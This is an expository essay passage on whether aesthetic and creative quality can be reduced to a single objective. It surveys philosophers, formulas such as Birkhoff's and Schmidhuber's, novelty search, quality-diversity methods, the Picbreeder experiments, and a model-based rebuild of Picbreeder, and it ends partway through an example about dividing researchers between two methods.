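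Sibley imagined a man without taste who studies many examples, works out some rules and often says the right thing. He objected that such a man only guesses that things are delicate without seeing that they are, and that a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations. But rules can serve as an objective if they are right often enough. Programs have done well at comparable tasks when the style is familiar. David Cope's music program EMI used rules to compose in the styles of famous composers, and its pieces once fooled professional musicians, according to *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production*. Cope had the composers' finished works to start from, so this is weak evidence about rules for a style that doesn't exist yet.

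Sibley's argument also leaves open the possibility that delicacy depends on plain features. If two pictures have the same colours and shapes, it is hard to see how only one could be delicate. There are finitely many digital images of any given size, so a gigantic table could in principle list each one as delicate or not. Someone would have to look at the pictures to fill it in, so the table would be useless as an objective, but the facts it would record could still exist.

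Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) suggests that even this table would be incomplete. He imagined a society whose artists make "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stand out from the wall in relief. People used to these works might find Picasso's flat picture cold or lifeless, where we find it violent. The table would therefore have to include the kind of art each picture belongs to, and nobody can list in advance the kinds that artists will invent.

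### Unity, complexity and intensity

Unity might always make a drawing better, even if it takes taste to see that the drawing is unified. Monroe Beardsley argued in *Aesthetics* (1958) that critics' reasons for praising a work come down to three: its unity (how well it holds together), its complexity (how much variety it contains) and the intensity of its qualities, such as tenderness or menace. He thought that each of these always counts in a work's favour. A critic who complains that a symphony is too unified probably means that it lacks variety.

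Other features help only some works, and Beardsley explained this by their effects on the three basic ones. A joke can make one tragedy more intense by contrast and weaken the tension in another. His explanation is a good answer to the argument that criticism has no general reasons because the same feature can improve one work and spoil another.

Beardsley and Sibley can both be right, since "unified" is on Sibley's list of words that take taste to apply. In a 1983 essay on Beardsley, Sibley agreed that some qualities count in favour of a work unless something else in it reverses their effect, though he didn't think all of them could be reduced to Beardsley's three criteria. Those criteria also leave many works unranked. A haiku, for example, may be more unified and more intense than a long novel but much less complex.

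### Pleasure and practices

Beardsley also tried to separate aesthetic value from other kinds. One person may say a collapsed bridge can't have been much good, and another that it was excellent while it lasted. The critic Geoffrey Scott thought architecture's several virtues were incommensurable. In *The Aesthetic Point of View*, Beardsley suggests judging a building separately from the practical, engineering and aesthetic points of view. Someone scoring its aesthetic value then doesn't have to weigh a beautiful ceiling against a leaking roof.

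Beardsley held that the aesthetic value of a building depends on the gratification it can give to people who experience it properly. This is a form of *aesthetic hedonism*, which holds that a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give worthwhile pleasure to people who understand it. Someone who thinks artistic value is only this capacity is a monist about art. Hedonism easily explains why anyone should care about art, since nobody needs a further reason to want worthwhile pleasure.

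But some great works are painful. Hedonists usually reply that a harrowing performance of *King Lear* is also absorbing and rewarding, which is a kind of pleasure. The reply is reasonable, but it makes it harder to believe that pleasure is a single quantity present in every case. A perfect forgery raises a different problem, because it looks exactly like the original but seems a lesser achievement. A hedonist can say that knowing who painted a picture changes the experience of it. But viewers who enjoy the original more because they admire the achievement seem to be valuing the achievement itself.

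In *Being for Beauty* (2018), Dominic Lopes argues that hedonism concentrates too much on spectators. People also act for aesthetic reasons when they edit films, restore paintings and plan gardens. A restorer has a reason to get a colour right even if other people will enjoy seeing it. Lopes proposes that aesthetic values give people reasons to do well in particular practices, each with its own standards. On this pluralist view, there may be no standard for comparing a garden with a film, because no practice has one. A hedonist will ask why a practice is worth joining, since people could develop strict standards for arranging matchsticks. Lopes can answer that achievement is worth having, but that doesn't obviously make every practice equally worthwhile.

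Hedonism is the easier theory to turn into a single objective, because it treats pleasure as a quantity to maximise. But the same poem gives different readers different amounts of pleasure. If a score averages these amounts, a poem that delights half the readers and bores the rest may score the same as one that mildly pleases them all. Someone also has to predict the pleasure before anyone has read the poem.

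### Rules that artists break

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued in "Lawful Creativity" (2008) that creative work has rules, even though artists and inventors often succeed by breaking the rules of their time. For example, before engines existed, lighting fuel inside a buggy broke an obvious rule of vehicle design. The idea was creative if the buggy drove away but just bad if it exploded, so breaking the rule was not enough to make it creative.

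Surprise isn't enough to make something creative either, because nobody would call a million-to-one quantum event creative. Yudkowsky proposes that a creative solution is high in a person's *preference ordering*, meaning that she likes the result, but low in her *search ordering*, meaning that she would have taken a long time to think of it. Calling a broken rule an improvement therefore presupposes a criterion for improvement.

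This refutes the idea that creativity has no standards. Kant similarly wrote that because there can be original nonsense, a work of genius must also be a model for others. But the argument doesn't establish that there is a single objective. Each successful departure from a rule may satisfy some criterion without all of them satisfying the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. Yudkowsky's answer is that people change their immediate goals to serve a more lasting one. For example, someone who wants to work with colleagues can replace a horse with a car, and later the car with a video call.

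His answer suits engineering better than art. People who had never imagined an engine could still have said that they wanted to travel faster. But when Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal, *Fountain*, to an exhibition in New York in 1917, the organisers refused to show it. Later critics admired it for making people ask what counts as art, which few of the organisers would have listed among the aims of sculpture. The organisers may already have valued work that changes how people think and failed to see that *Fountain* would do so. However, a criterion that broad would also admit many dull provocations.

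People can recognise good work without being able to state their criterion, just as English speakers can notice ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. Linguists have worked out many of those rules from speakers' judgements, so a formula for good work might be found in the same way. But grammar changes slowly, and people don't admire speakers for changing it. Kant thought that a genius gives art a new rule, which other people can learn only from the finished work. If he was right, a critic with a perfect account of all past art might still lack the criterion by which people will admire the next great work. A true ranking of works could still exist, but nobody could write it down in advance.

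### Order divided by complexity

The oldest idea for a formula is that beauty combines unity with variety. In the 1720s, Francis Hutcheson thought this combination was the one property that reliably gives aesthetic pleasure. He believed that increasing either one while keeping the other fixed makes a thing more beautiful, so he ranked a regular pentagon above a square. *Aesthetics, Problems of* points out that it is hard to say whether something has the right degree of unity or variety.

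The mathematician George Birkhoff turned the idea into a calculation in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933). His formula divides order by complexity:

M = O / C

For a polygon, C is the number of different straight lines its sides lie on. O is the total of one point for symmetry about a vertical axis, one for looking balanced, up to three for looking the same when rotated, and up to two for fitting a horizontal and vertical grid, minus points for unpleasant features such as very sharp angles. A square with a horizontal base gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 points for order. Its sides lie on four lines, so its score is 6/4 = 1.5, the highest of the 90 polygons that Birkhoff ranked.

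Psychologists soon asked people which of these polygons they preferred, and the formula mostly predicted their answers poorly. In the early 1940s Hans Eysenck concluded that people like complexity as well as order, and proposed multiplying the two. The table applies both formulas to three shapes, counting order and complexity as Birkhoff did.

| Shape | Order | Complexity | Order ÷ complexity | Order × complexity |
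|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Rectangle | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Cross with equal arms | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 48 |

The cross comes last under Birkhoff's formula, which divides order by complexity, and first under Eysenck's, which multiplies them. Both formulas also give strange results for complicated shapes. No polygon can get more than seven points for order, so under Birkhoff's formula a shape whose sides lie on 20 lines can't score above 0.35, however attractive it is. Under Eysenck's, a shape with six points for order could always score higher by having more lines. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1971 that people like moderate complexity best, which neither formula allows.

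When Thomas Jacobsen and Lea Höfel (2002) asked people to judge abstract patterns, symmetry mattered most on average, followed by complexity, but people differed so much that the average described some of them badly. Birkhoff's failure shows that a formula's precision is worth little if nobody has checked its components against what people like. It doesn't show that every formula must fail, since he chose the points himself and could have chosen others.

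### Interest as learning

What counts as moderate complexity depends on the observer. A chess game that bewilders a beginner may be routine for a master. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber therefore makes the observer part of his theory, which he has developed in papers since the 1990s. He treats an observer as someone who tries to find the shortest description of what she sees or hears. An observer who notices that a sequence of a thousand bits alternates between 0 and 1, for example, can describe it in a few words instead of writing out every bit.

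Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if she can describe them briefly, and interesting if her description is getting shorter:

interest = (length of description before learning − length after learning) / time taken

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to describe a piece of music. She then notices that the second half repeats the first in another key, which shortens her description to 700 bits. Her reward is the 300 bits saved. If another hearing shortens it only to 690, her reward is 10 and she is getting bored. Pure noise gives no reward because it has no pattern to find, and neither does a nursery rhyme she knows by heart, because she can't describe it any more briefly. A fair calculation includes the bits needed to record the new pattern itself. Otherwise, she could memorise the whole piece, call it a pattern and count almost all 1,000 bits as saved.

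Rewarding compression is a clear improvement on rewarding surprise. A program rewarded for whatever it failed to predict could watch television static forever, whereas one rewarded for compression would stop watching it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the measure can also be calculated, because it uses the description the observer has rather than the shortest possible one.

The score depends on the work, the observer and the time. Newton's law of gravitation describes falling apples and the orbits of planets with the same equation, so it scores high for a student who has just understood it and zero for a physicist who has used it for years. A journal could score a paper by how much its readers would learn from it, but the score would change with the readers. Schmidhuber's theory also separates a song's beauty from its interest, so it can explain why people replay songs they have nothing left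 to learn from, but it has no rule for weighing beauty against interest.

An arbitrary cipher creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose someone invents a code and writes a message that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a solver finds the key and reduces her description to 700. She earns 300 bits, just as the listener did, though she learns nothing about anything except that message. Plenty of people enjoy puzzles, so Schmidhuber could say that the cipher is interesting while she is solving it, but that would be a poor reason to fund research on it. Yudkowsky sharpened the objection in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) by imagining a device that produces encrypted messages and then reveals the keys. Each key makes a long description much shorter, so anyone who wanted only compression progress could sit in front of the device instead of doing science.

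A natural fix is to reward patterns that apply widely. The law of gravitation shortens the description of countless observations, while the key shortens the description of one message. That would be enough for an observer who cannot produce her own data, but one who can could write a million messages in the same code before looking for the key, and then save 300 bits on each. Another fix is to count only data that are worth understanding. Schmidhuber allows his artificial learners to receive other rewards, which could include this judgement, but the judgement doesn't come from compression. The aim of truth had the same problem with blades of grass. Anyone who wants to measure how interesting a theorem is may therefore have to start from what mathematicians find interesting.

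### Original and useful

Most psychologists and philosophers who study creativity define it as producing things that are both new and valuable or, in another common wording, original and useful. This rules out noise, which is new but has no value, and nursery rhymes, which may be charming but aren't new. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* reports wide disagreement about what counts as valuable. The word may mean practically useful, good in itself, worth money, or acceptable to people who work in the field. On the last reading, most of Emily Dickinson's poems became creative after she died, because she published only a handful in her lifetime. Some philosophers drop the value condition because they think an idea can be creative without having any value.

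"New" is ambiguous too. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from one that nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who rediscovers a theorem has been creative in the first sense but not the second, so a journal wouldn't publish her proof.

Some philosophers add that creativity requires intention, because people deserve credit only for what they do deliberately. If they are right, an artist's picture may be creative while an identical pattern left by spilled paint is not, and nobody could measure creativity from outputs alone. An objective could still score the two pictures for novelty and quality, and their scores would be equal. A high score for creativity also doesn't make something the best work of its kind. The journal's paper A may be an excellent replication without being creative.

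*Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems* (Bhattacharjya, 2016) examines what happens when people turn the definition of creativity into a numerical score. Suppose novelty and quality are each rated from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.7 times novelty plus 0.3 times quality.

| Work | Novelty | Quality | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scribble | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
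| Polished, conventional drawing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Fairly new, fairly good drawing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The scribble gets the highest weighted sum, although it has no quality. Multiplying novelty by quality gives it a score of 0, which fits the definition better because a creative work has to be both new and valuable.

But when scores are multiplied, the ranking can depend on where the scale starts. Suppose one cartoon caption gets 1 for humour and 5 for originality on a scale from 1 to 5, and another gets 2 for each. The products are 5 and 4, so the first caption wins. If the judges had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 and 1, and the second would win. Someone who multiplies therefore has to decide whether the lowest grade means no humour at all or only very little.

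Adding scores relies on a different assumption. In a study by Robert Sternberg and colleagues, students wrote captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, and judges rated each caption for cleverness, humour and originality and added the three scores. Bhattacharjya points out that this is correct only if the amount of humour a judge would give up for more originality doesn't depend on how clever the caption is. He suspects that it often does. A judge might accept less humour in exchange for originality in a very clever caption, because the cleverness makes up for the lost humour, but refuse the same trade in a stupid one. He had no data on the judges' trade-offs, but anyone using such a score could ask the judges about them.

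He also simulated a program that recommends the work with the highest average of novelty and quality from a random set of 2 to 20. When the user's real preferences were very different from a simple average, she lost about 10 to 12 per cent of the possible value. This loss is fairly small, so a rough formula may be good enough for choosing among existing works. However, the simulated works had random scores, whereas an artist or program trying to score highly would look for works like the scribble. In another of Bhattacharjya's simulations, adding random variation to a program's output improved its score, because the score counted how many works passed certain thresholds.

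The choice of formula sometimes hardly matters. Anna Jordanous had judges score three jazz-improvising programs on fourteen aspects of creativity, and Bhattacharjya grouped those aspects into four.

| Aspect | GAmprovising | GenJam | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music produced | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Creative process | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge and abilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Interaction with surroundings | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

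The judges scored GenJam above GAmprovising on all four aspects and below Voyager only on interaction, by 0.02. If the other three aspects had equal weights, interaction would need more than 93 per cent of the total weight for Voyager to win. GenJam is therefore best on almost any weighting, but the size of its lead depends on how the scores are combined. Its average is about 1.4 times Voyager's, while the product of its four scores is more than four times Voyager's.

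These scores came from people who had listened to the music. Researchers have also proposed rules that could be applied without a new panel each time. The most notable are Graeme Ritchie's criteria, which use ratings of how typical and how good a program's outputs are. Jordanous (2022), in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?*, reports that researchers now seldom use Ritchie's criteria. Critics objected that the criteria ignore how a program works, and users had to agree on suitable thresholds for each art form.

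Jordanous accepts that there is no single test for creativity, but argues that researchers should still agree on imperfect measures for particular tasks, such as generating stories. She points out that text generation advanced quickly even though people who built the systems often borrowed a measure designed for machine translation. This is some evidence that a rough proxy can be useful, though the field might have advanced with a different measure or without one. She worries most about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. She proposes a regular competition in which specialists in each art set the tasks and the measures, and she expects that the measures may have to change.

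## Whether pursuing an objective is the way to reach it

Even a perfect measure of quality could be a poor guide to producing good work. In the earlier journal example, a laboratory that kept only higher-scoring revisions never reached the best paper, because that paper's first draft scored too low. Computer scientists have run experiments to find out when this happens.

Many of these experiments use evolutionary computation. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects some as parents, and randomly changes copies of them to produce the next generation. The parents are normally the candidates that score highest on an objective.

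### How a rising score can lead to a dead end

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that this way of selecting parents often defeats its own purpose.

1. To guide a search, an objective has to score unfinished attempts, and it usually scores them by how close they are to the goal.
2. A search can reach an ambitious goal only through *stepping stones*, which are intermediate results that make later ones possible.
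3. Many stepping stones don't resemble the goal, and some look further from it than a dead end does.
4. A search that keeps the attempts closest to the goal therefore throws those stepping stones away.
5. So rewarding closeness to an ambitious goal can prevent a search from reaching it.

Lehman and Stanley call an objective *deceptive* if following it leads the search the wrong way. For example, a program that scores two-legged robots by how far they travel will favour one that falls a long way forward over one that swings its legs rhythmically but topples at once, although walking requires the rhythm. They compare a deceptive objective to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, while pushing them together, which seems to trap them further, loosens it.

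The third step is the most open to dispute. If each stepping stone looked more like the goal than the one before, rewarding closeness to the goal would work well. Lehman and Stanley offer only a rule of thumb that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious. They also define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary search won't solve in a reasonable time, so such a search fails on deceptive problems by definition. The argument therefore depends on how many of the goals that scientists and artists care about are deceptive.

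Programmers could already deal with dead ends by setting a series of easier goals, occasionally accepting a worse result, or protecting unusual candidates from competition. Lehman and Stanley argue that setting easier goals requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, and that the other methods still rely on a misleading score.

### Rewarding what is new

Lehman and Stanley instead propose rewarding candidates for being different from earlier ones, reasoning that anything really new might be a stepping stone. Their algorithm, *novelty search*, has five steps.

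1. Test each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them: novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.
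4. Select the most novel candidates as parents of the next generation.
5. Stop if any candidate has reached the goal, and otherwise start again.

The goal is used only to decide when to end the search. Suppose that earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and that *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. One that stops at 7 metres has a novelty of 4.5, the average of its distances from the two nearest earlier stops (4 and 5 metres). Once several robots have stopped near 7 metres, stopping there again adds little novelty, so the search shifts to other places.

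Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for anything new is faster than it sounds, because a huge number of different control programs make a robot do the same thing, so there are far fewer behaviours to find than programs. They also used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts, so the search tends to find simple behaviours first. Once the two-legged robots have fallen over in all the easy ways, the next new behaviour is to stay upright for a while.

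They tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes that had dead ends close to the goal. The robots could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the program selected the most novel robots, a second selected those that stopped at the shortest straight-line distance from the goal, and a third selected at random. The table gives the number of runs in which at least one robot reached the goal.

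| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze it always succeeded, but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search also did better with two-legged robots. Over 50 runs, its best walkers travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for the best walkers produced by selecting for distance.

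The result holds in more than one maze. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, compared methods in four hand-designed deceptive mazes, two of them new, and in 60 computer-generated ones. Novelty search again beat the search for closeness. Their own method, surprise search, also beat it. Surprise search predicts from recent generations where the next robots will stop and rewards robots for stopping somewhere else. It solved the 60 generated mazes faster and more often than novelty search.

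### From mazes to science and art

Novelty search still maximises a score, so the experiments are evidence against scoring attempts by their closeness to a goal, not against all scoring. But novelty can't define the best output, because an attempt's novelty depends on which earlier attempts are in the archive. A robot that reaches the goal is no more novel than one that reaches an equally unexplored corner, so someone still has to recognise the solution. That is easy in a maze and fairly easy with a mathematical proof, but Hume's critics might need years to recognise a great poem.

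The experimenter also has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared the places where robots stopped, which is a natural choice when the goal is a place. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Papers have no equally natural basis for comparison, since they can differ in subject, method, conclusion or length. Gravina and colleagues mention that researchers have compared evolved art by properties such as brightness and symmetry, but a large set of pictures could vary in both and all be dull.

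The maze's walls also help, because an enclosed maze has only so many places to stop, and a program that keeps finding new ones has a good chance of finding the goal. With two outer walls removed, robots could count as novel just by wandering off in slightly different directions, and the search succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2, which isn't significantly different, so this result gives no reason to prefer either method. Research and art are more like the open maze, since people can always write another paper or poem that is new but not worth reading. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard. Referees do something similar when they reject papers with bad data, however original.

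Straight-line distance is a crude guide to progress in a maze, so a defender of objectives could say that the experiment used a bad one. Scoring robots by the length of the remaining route would have guided the search reliably at every turn, but measuring that length requires a map that shows the way, and no such map exists for an unsolved scientific problem.

People can, however, reason about which intermediate steps a goal requires. A chemist who knows that a reaction needs a catalyst can look for one, even though a catalyst looks nothing like the product she wants. Someone in a maze will walk away from the exit if she can see that the direct path is blocked. The programs in these experiments couldn't plan this way when they selected parents. The experiments are therefore better evidence about keeping whatever looks closest to success than about pursuing a goal intelligently.

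Some goals have been reached through work done for other reasons, and others by pursuing them directly. John Ambrose Fleming invented a vacuum tube in 1904 to detect radio signals, and the ENIAC computer, completed in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes. A funder in 1904 who wanted a calculating machine and judged inventions by how well they calculated would have had no reason to support Fleming. But the United States set out in 1961 to land a person on the Moon and succeeded in 1969. Lehman and Stanley's supporters can say that most of the stepping stones to the Moon, such as large rockets, were already in place. This may be right, but they could say it about any goal reached on purpose, so they need a way to tell beforehand which goals are too ambitious to pursue directly.

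Modest goals are often easy to reach directly, as the medium maze shows. Lehman and Stanley accept this and warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective. Novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find rough solutions and then an objective to refine them.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Other researchers have combined the two aims in a single search. *Quality diversity* methods look for a large set of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) explains that these methods reward difference across the whole search but make candidates compete on quality only with similar ones.

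The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The experimenter first chooses some features and divides the possible combinations of them into cells. For robots in a maze, each cell could be a small area of the floor. The program puts each new candidate in the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or if the candidate scores higher than the one already there. It then picks parents from any occupied cell.

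This would solve the laboratory's problem in the journal example. Its replication scores 11, and the first draft of its new theory scores 9. If replications and theories belong to different cells, the laboratory keeps both and can revise the theory until it scores 13. The objective is the same, but the laboratory no longer discards the draft for scoring lower than a different kind of paper.

Keeping many kinds of solution can also lead to a better single solution. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compared three ways of designing robots that move, and the quality diversity method found the best robot. Someone still has to choose the cells within which solutions compete. If the laboratory had sorted its papers by length, the draft might have shared a cell with the replication and lost to it.

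In *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), Boldi, Ding and Spector found that a program can sometimes escape dead ends without measuring diversity. They tested programs on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The number of squares the knight visits before breaking a rule is an obvious but deceptive score, because a path that covers 63 squares may have little in common with one that covers all 64.

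They split the score into separate scores for different parts of the board. To choose a parent, their program puts these scores in a random order. It keeps the candidates that do best on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and so on. Because the order changes every time, the program sometimes chooses a path that covers one corner perfectly but does badly elsewhere. With 16 or 64 scores, the program found longer tours than MAP-Elites, and it found the best solution faster in a deceptive maze. But MAP-Elites generally explored more widely when the task was to reach as many parts of a maze as possible.

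The separate scores add up to the original objective, so the program was pursuing the same goal as before. Some of the trouble that seems to come from having a goal can therefore come from reducing progress to one number. A total doesn't show which parts of an attempt are good, and those parts may be what a later attempt needs. However, the method requires a task whose score divides naturally into parts. One corner of a chessboard is easy to score separately, but there may be no way to do this with part of a scientific theory.

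### Pictures that nobody set out to make

All these methods have trouble distinguishing interesting differences from trivial ones. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) describes measuring "interestingness" as the main challenge for quality diversity, because in most fields many ways of being different lead nowhere. The website Picbreeder, which ran from 2008 to about 2016, avoided this problem by letting people choose what was interesting.

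Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more parents from 15 pictures, and the site produced a new set of variations. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and others could continue breeding from them. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of every point from its position, and the NEAT algorithm changed the networks from one generation to the next. The site as a whole had no goal, though individual visitors may have had their own.

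Most pictures that such networks can produce are shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including faces, butterflies, cars and a skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the visitors who chose them weren't trying to make a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that visitors who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating.

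Woolley and Stanley tested whether a program could find the same pictures when given them as targets. They used Picbreeder's own software to evolve six of the site's pictures again, but replaced visitors' choices with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and lasted up to 30,000 generations. The last column of the table gives the number of generations that led to each original picture.

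| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

To check whether the program was comparing pictures badly, Woolley and Stanley gave it the correct network structure for the simple pattern, so that it only had to adjust five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They add that a better comparison would have made the search for the eye harder. The early ancestors of the original eye look nothing like an eye, so a score that measures resemblance more accurately penalises them more heavily. This is good evidence that stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to.

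The Picbreeder result is much weaker evidence that people reach a goal sooner by not aiming at it. The count of 74 generations behind the skull leaves out all the breeding on Picbreeder that led elsewhere. The experimenters also chose the skull as a target only after somebody had found it. If Picbreeder had started again from nothing, its visitors would probably never have produced that skull. Similarly, dealing a shuffled pack of cards always produces an extremely unlikely order, but it isn't a good way to reach an order chosen in advance.

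Woolley and Stanley largely accept this point. They agree that evolving the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and say that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures of some kind. This is encouraging for a scientist who would be happy with any important discovery, but less helpful for one who needs a treatment for a particular disease. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) draws the suitably cautious conclusion that the failed runs hint at opportunities people may miss if they rely only on searching for an objective.

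### The same skull from a different network

The failure also depended on the method of search. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that work. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce the Picbreeder skull, and the copy was effectively identical to the original. So a program can reach the skull by pursuing it as an objective.

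The researchers helped the program by giving it both the finished picture of the skull and the structure of the network that visitors had bred. They first had to rearrange that structure into regular layers because gradient descent failed otherwise. Matching a finished work is a useful objective for copying it, but nobody could have used that objective to discover the skull.

The two networks draw the same skull in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early in the calculation, and separate parts of the network correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Adjusting a single connection can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the skull doesn't become symmetrical until the last layer, and adjusting any connection distorts the picture in a meaningless way. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between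 the original butterfly and a trained copy.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that Picbreeder favoured networks that, when changed slightly, produce varied pictures people find compelling, because visitors were choosing among those variations. Gradient descent only reduces the error in one picture, so the network's ability to produce other good pictures doesn't affect its training.

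The difference matters because people build on earlier work. A score based only on the picture would be the same for both skulls, but the Picbreeder network would be a much better starting point for breeding a new face. Similarly, two proofs can establish the same theorem, but only one may help mathematicians prove others. An objective that scores finished outputs may therefore miss part of their value, even if it measures their visible qualities perfectly.

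Whether having an objective caused the disorder is less clear. Kumar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that Picbreeder's search is superior to ordinary training. Picbreeder also differed in starting from tiny networks and adding parts gradually. Woolley and Stanley's experiment partly separates these explanations, because they used the same growing networks with a target. Their successful copies of the crescent needed about 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, so aiming at a target seems to have made the networks less economical. But those runs also lasted for thousands of generations, which gave the networks much more time to accumulate unnecessary parts. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised networks if they have suitable numbers of layers and connections, so training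 towards an objective doesn't inevitably produce the disorder.

### Replacing the visitors

If having no goal were enough to explain Picbreeder's success, anything else that chooses pictures without a goal should do about as well. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, AI systems that take both pictures and text as input. The models received a short description of the site but no instructions about what to make. In each session, a model started from a published picture or from new random ones, bred 20 generations and published one result. The researchers ran each version of the experiment six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

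To measure how varied the published pictures were, the researchers used a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. They then picked 100 pictures that were as far apart as possible and calculated the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 would contain all the others. A larger radius, which they call visual coverage, means a more varied collection. They did the same with one-sentence captions that a model wrote for the pictures.

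| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Coverage of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Models with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Models with default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With default settings, the models' collections were hardly more varied than random ones. They contained more recognisable objects, but also dozens of trivial variations on the same few shapes. The models kept returning to those shapes even when the researchers randomised some choices within each session. Having no goal was therefore not enough to produce variety. The visitors' varied tastes probably mattered too, although the experiment can't show how much, since people and models differ in many other ways.

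The researchers tried to imitate that variety by giving the models written personalities. With only ten personalities, each model tended to produce a narrow range of pictures. One whose personality was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" produced a large set of almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, visual coverage came close to the human figure, and the captions were slightly more varied than those for the human pictures. But between 10 and 20 per cent of the models' pictures were intricate, mostly grey patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret. These patterns raised the measured variety of the captions, which partly explains why the models scored higher than people on that measure.

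The researchers also traced the ancestry of two similar pictures of cars. People bred one from a face, an eye and a frog. The models bred the other from an abstract bird, by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. The researchers chose these examples themselves, but the examples fit their general impression that people took bigger leaps between published pictures, while the models moved between things that were already alike.

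## Whether the best collection consists of the best single items

Variety is a property of a whole set of pictures, papers or poems, so scoring each item separately doesn't measure it. This omission does no harm if the collection claim is true, that is, if the best body of work consists of the items that score highest individually. The way scientists divide their work provides a simple counterexample to that claim.

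### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use method A or method B, and each method's chance of success depends on how many of them use it.

| Researchers using the method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Five | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Method A is more likely to succeed than method B, whether ten researchers use it or five. Someone who compared the methods one at a time would put all ten researchers on A, giving the group a 0.8 probability of success. But if five researchers use each method, A fails with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. If these failures are independent, both methods fail with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the group succeeds with probability 0.82. Once five researchers are using A, another five raise the group's probability of success by 0.12 if they try B, but only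 by 0.1 if they join A.

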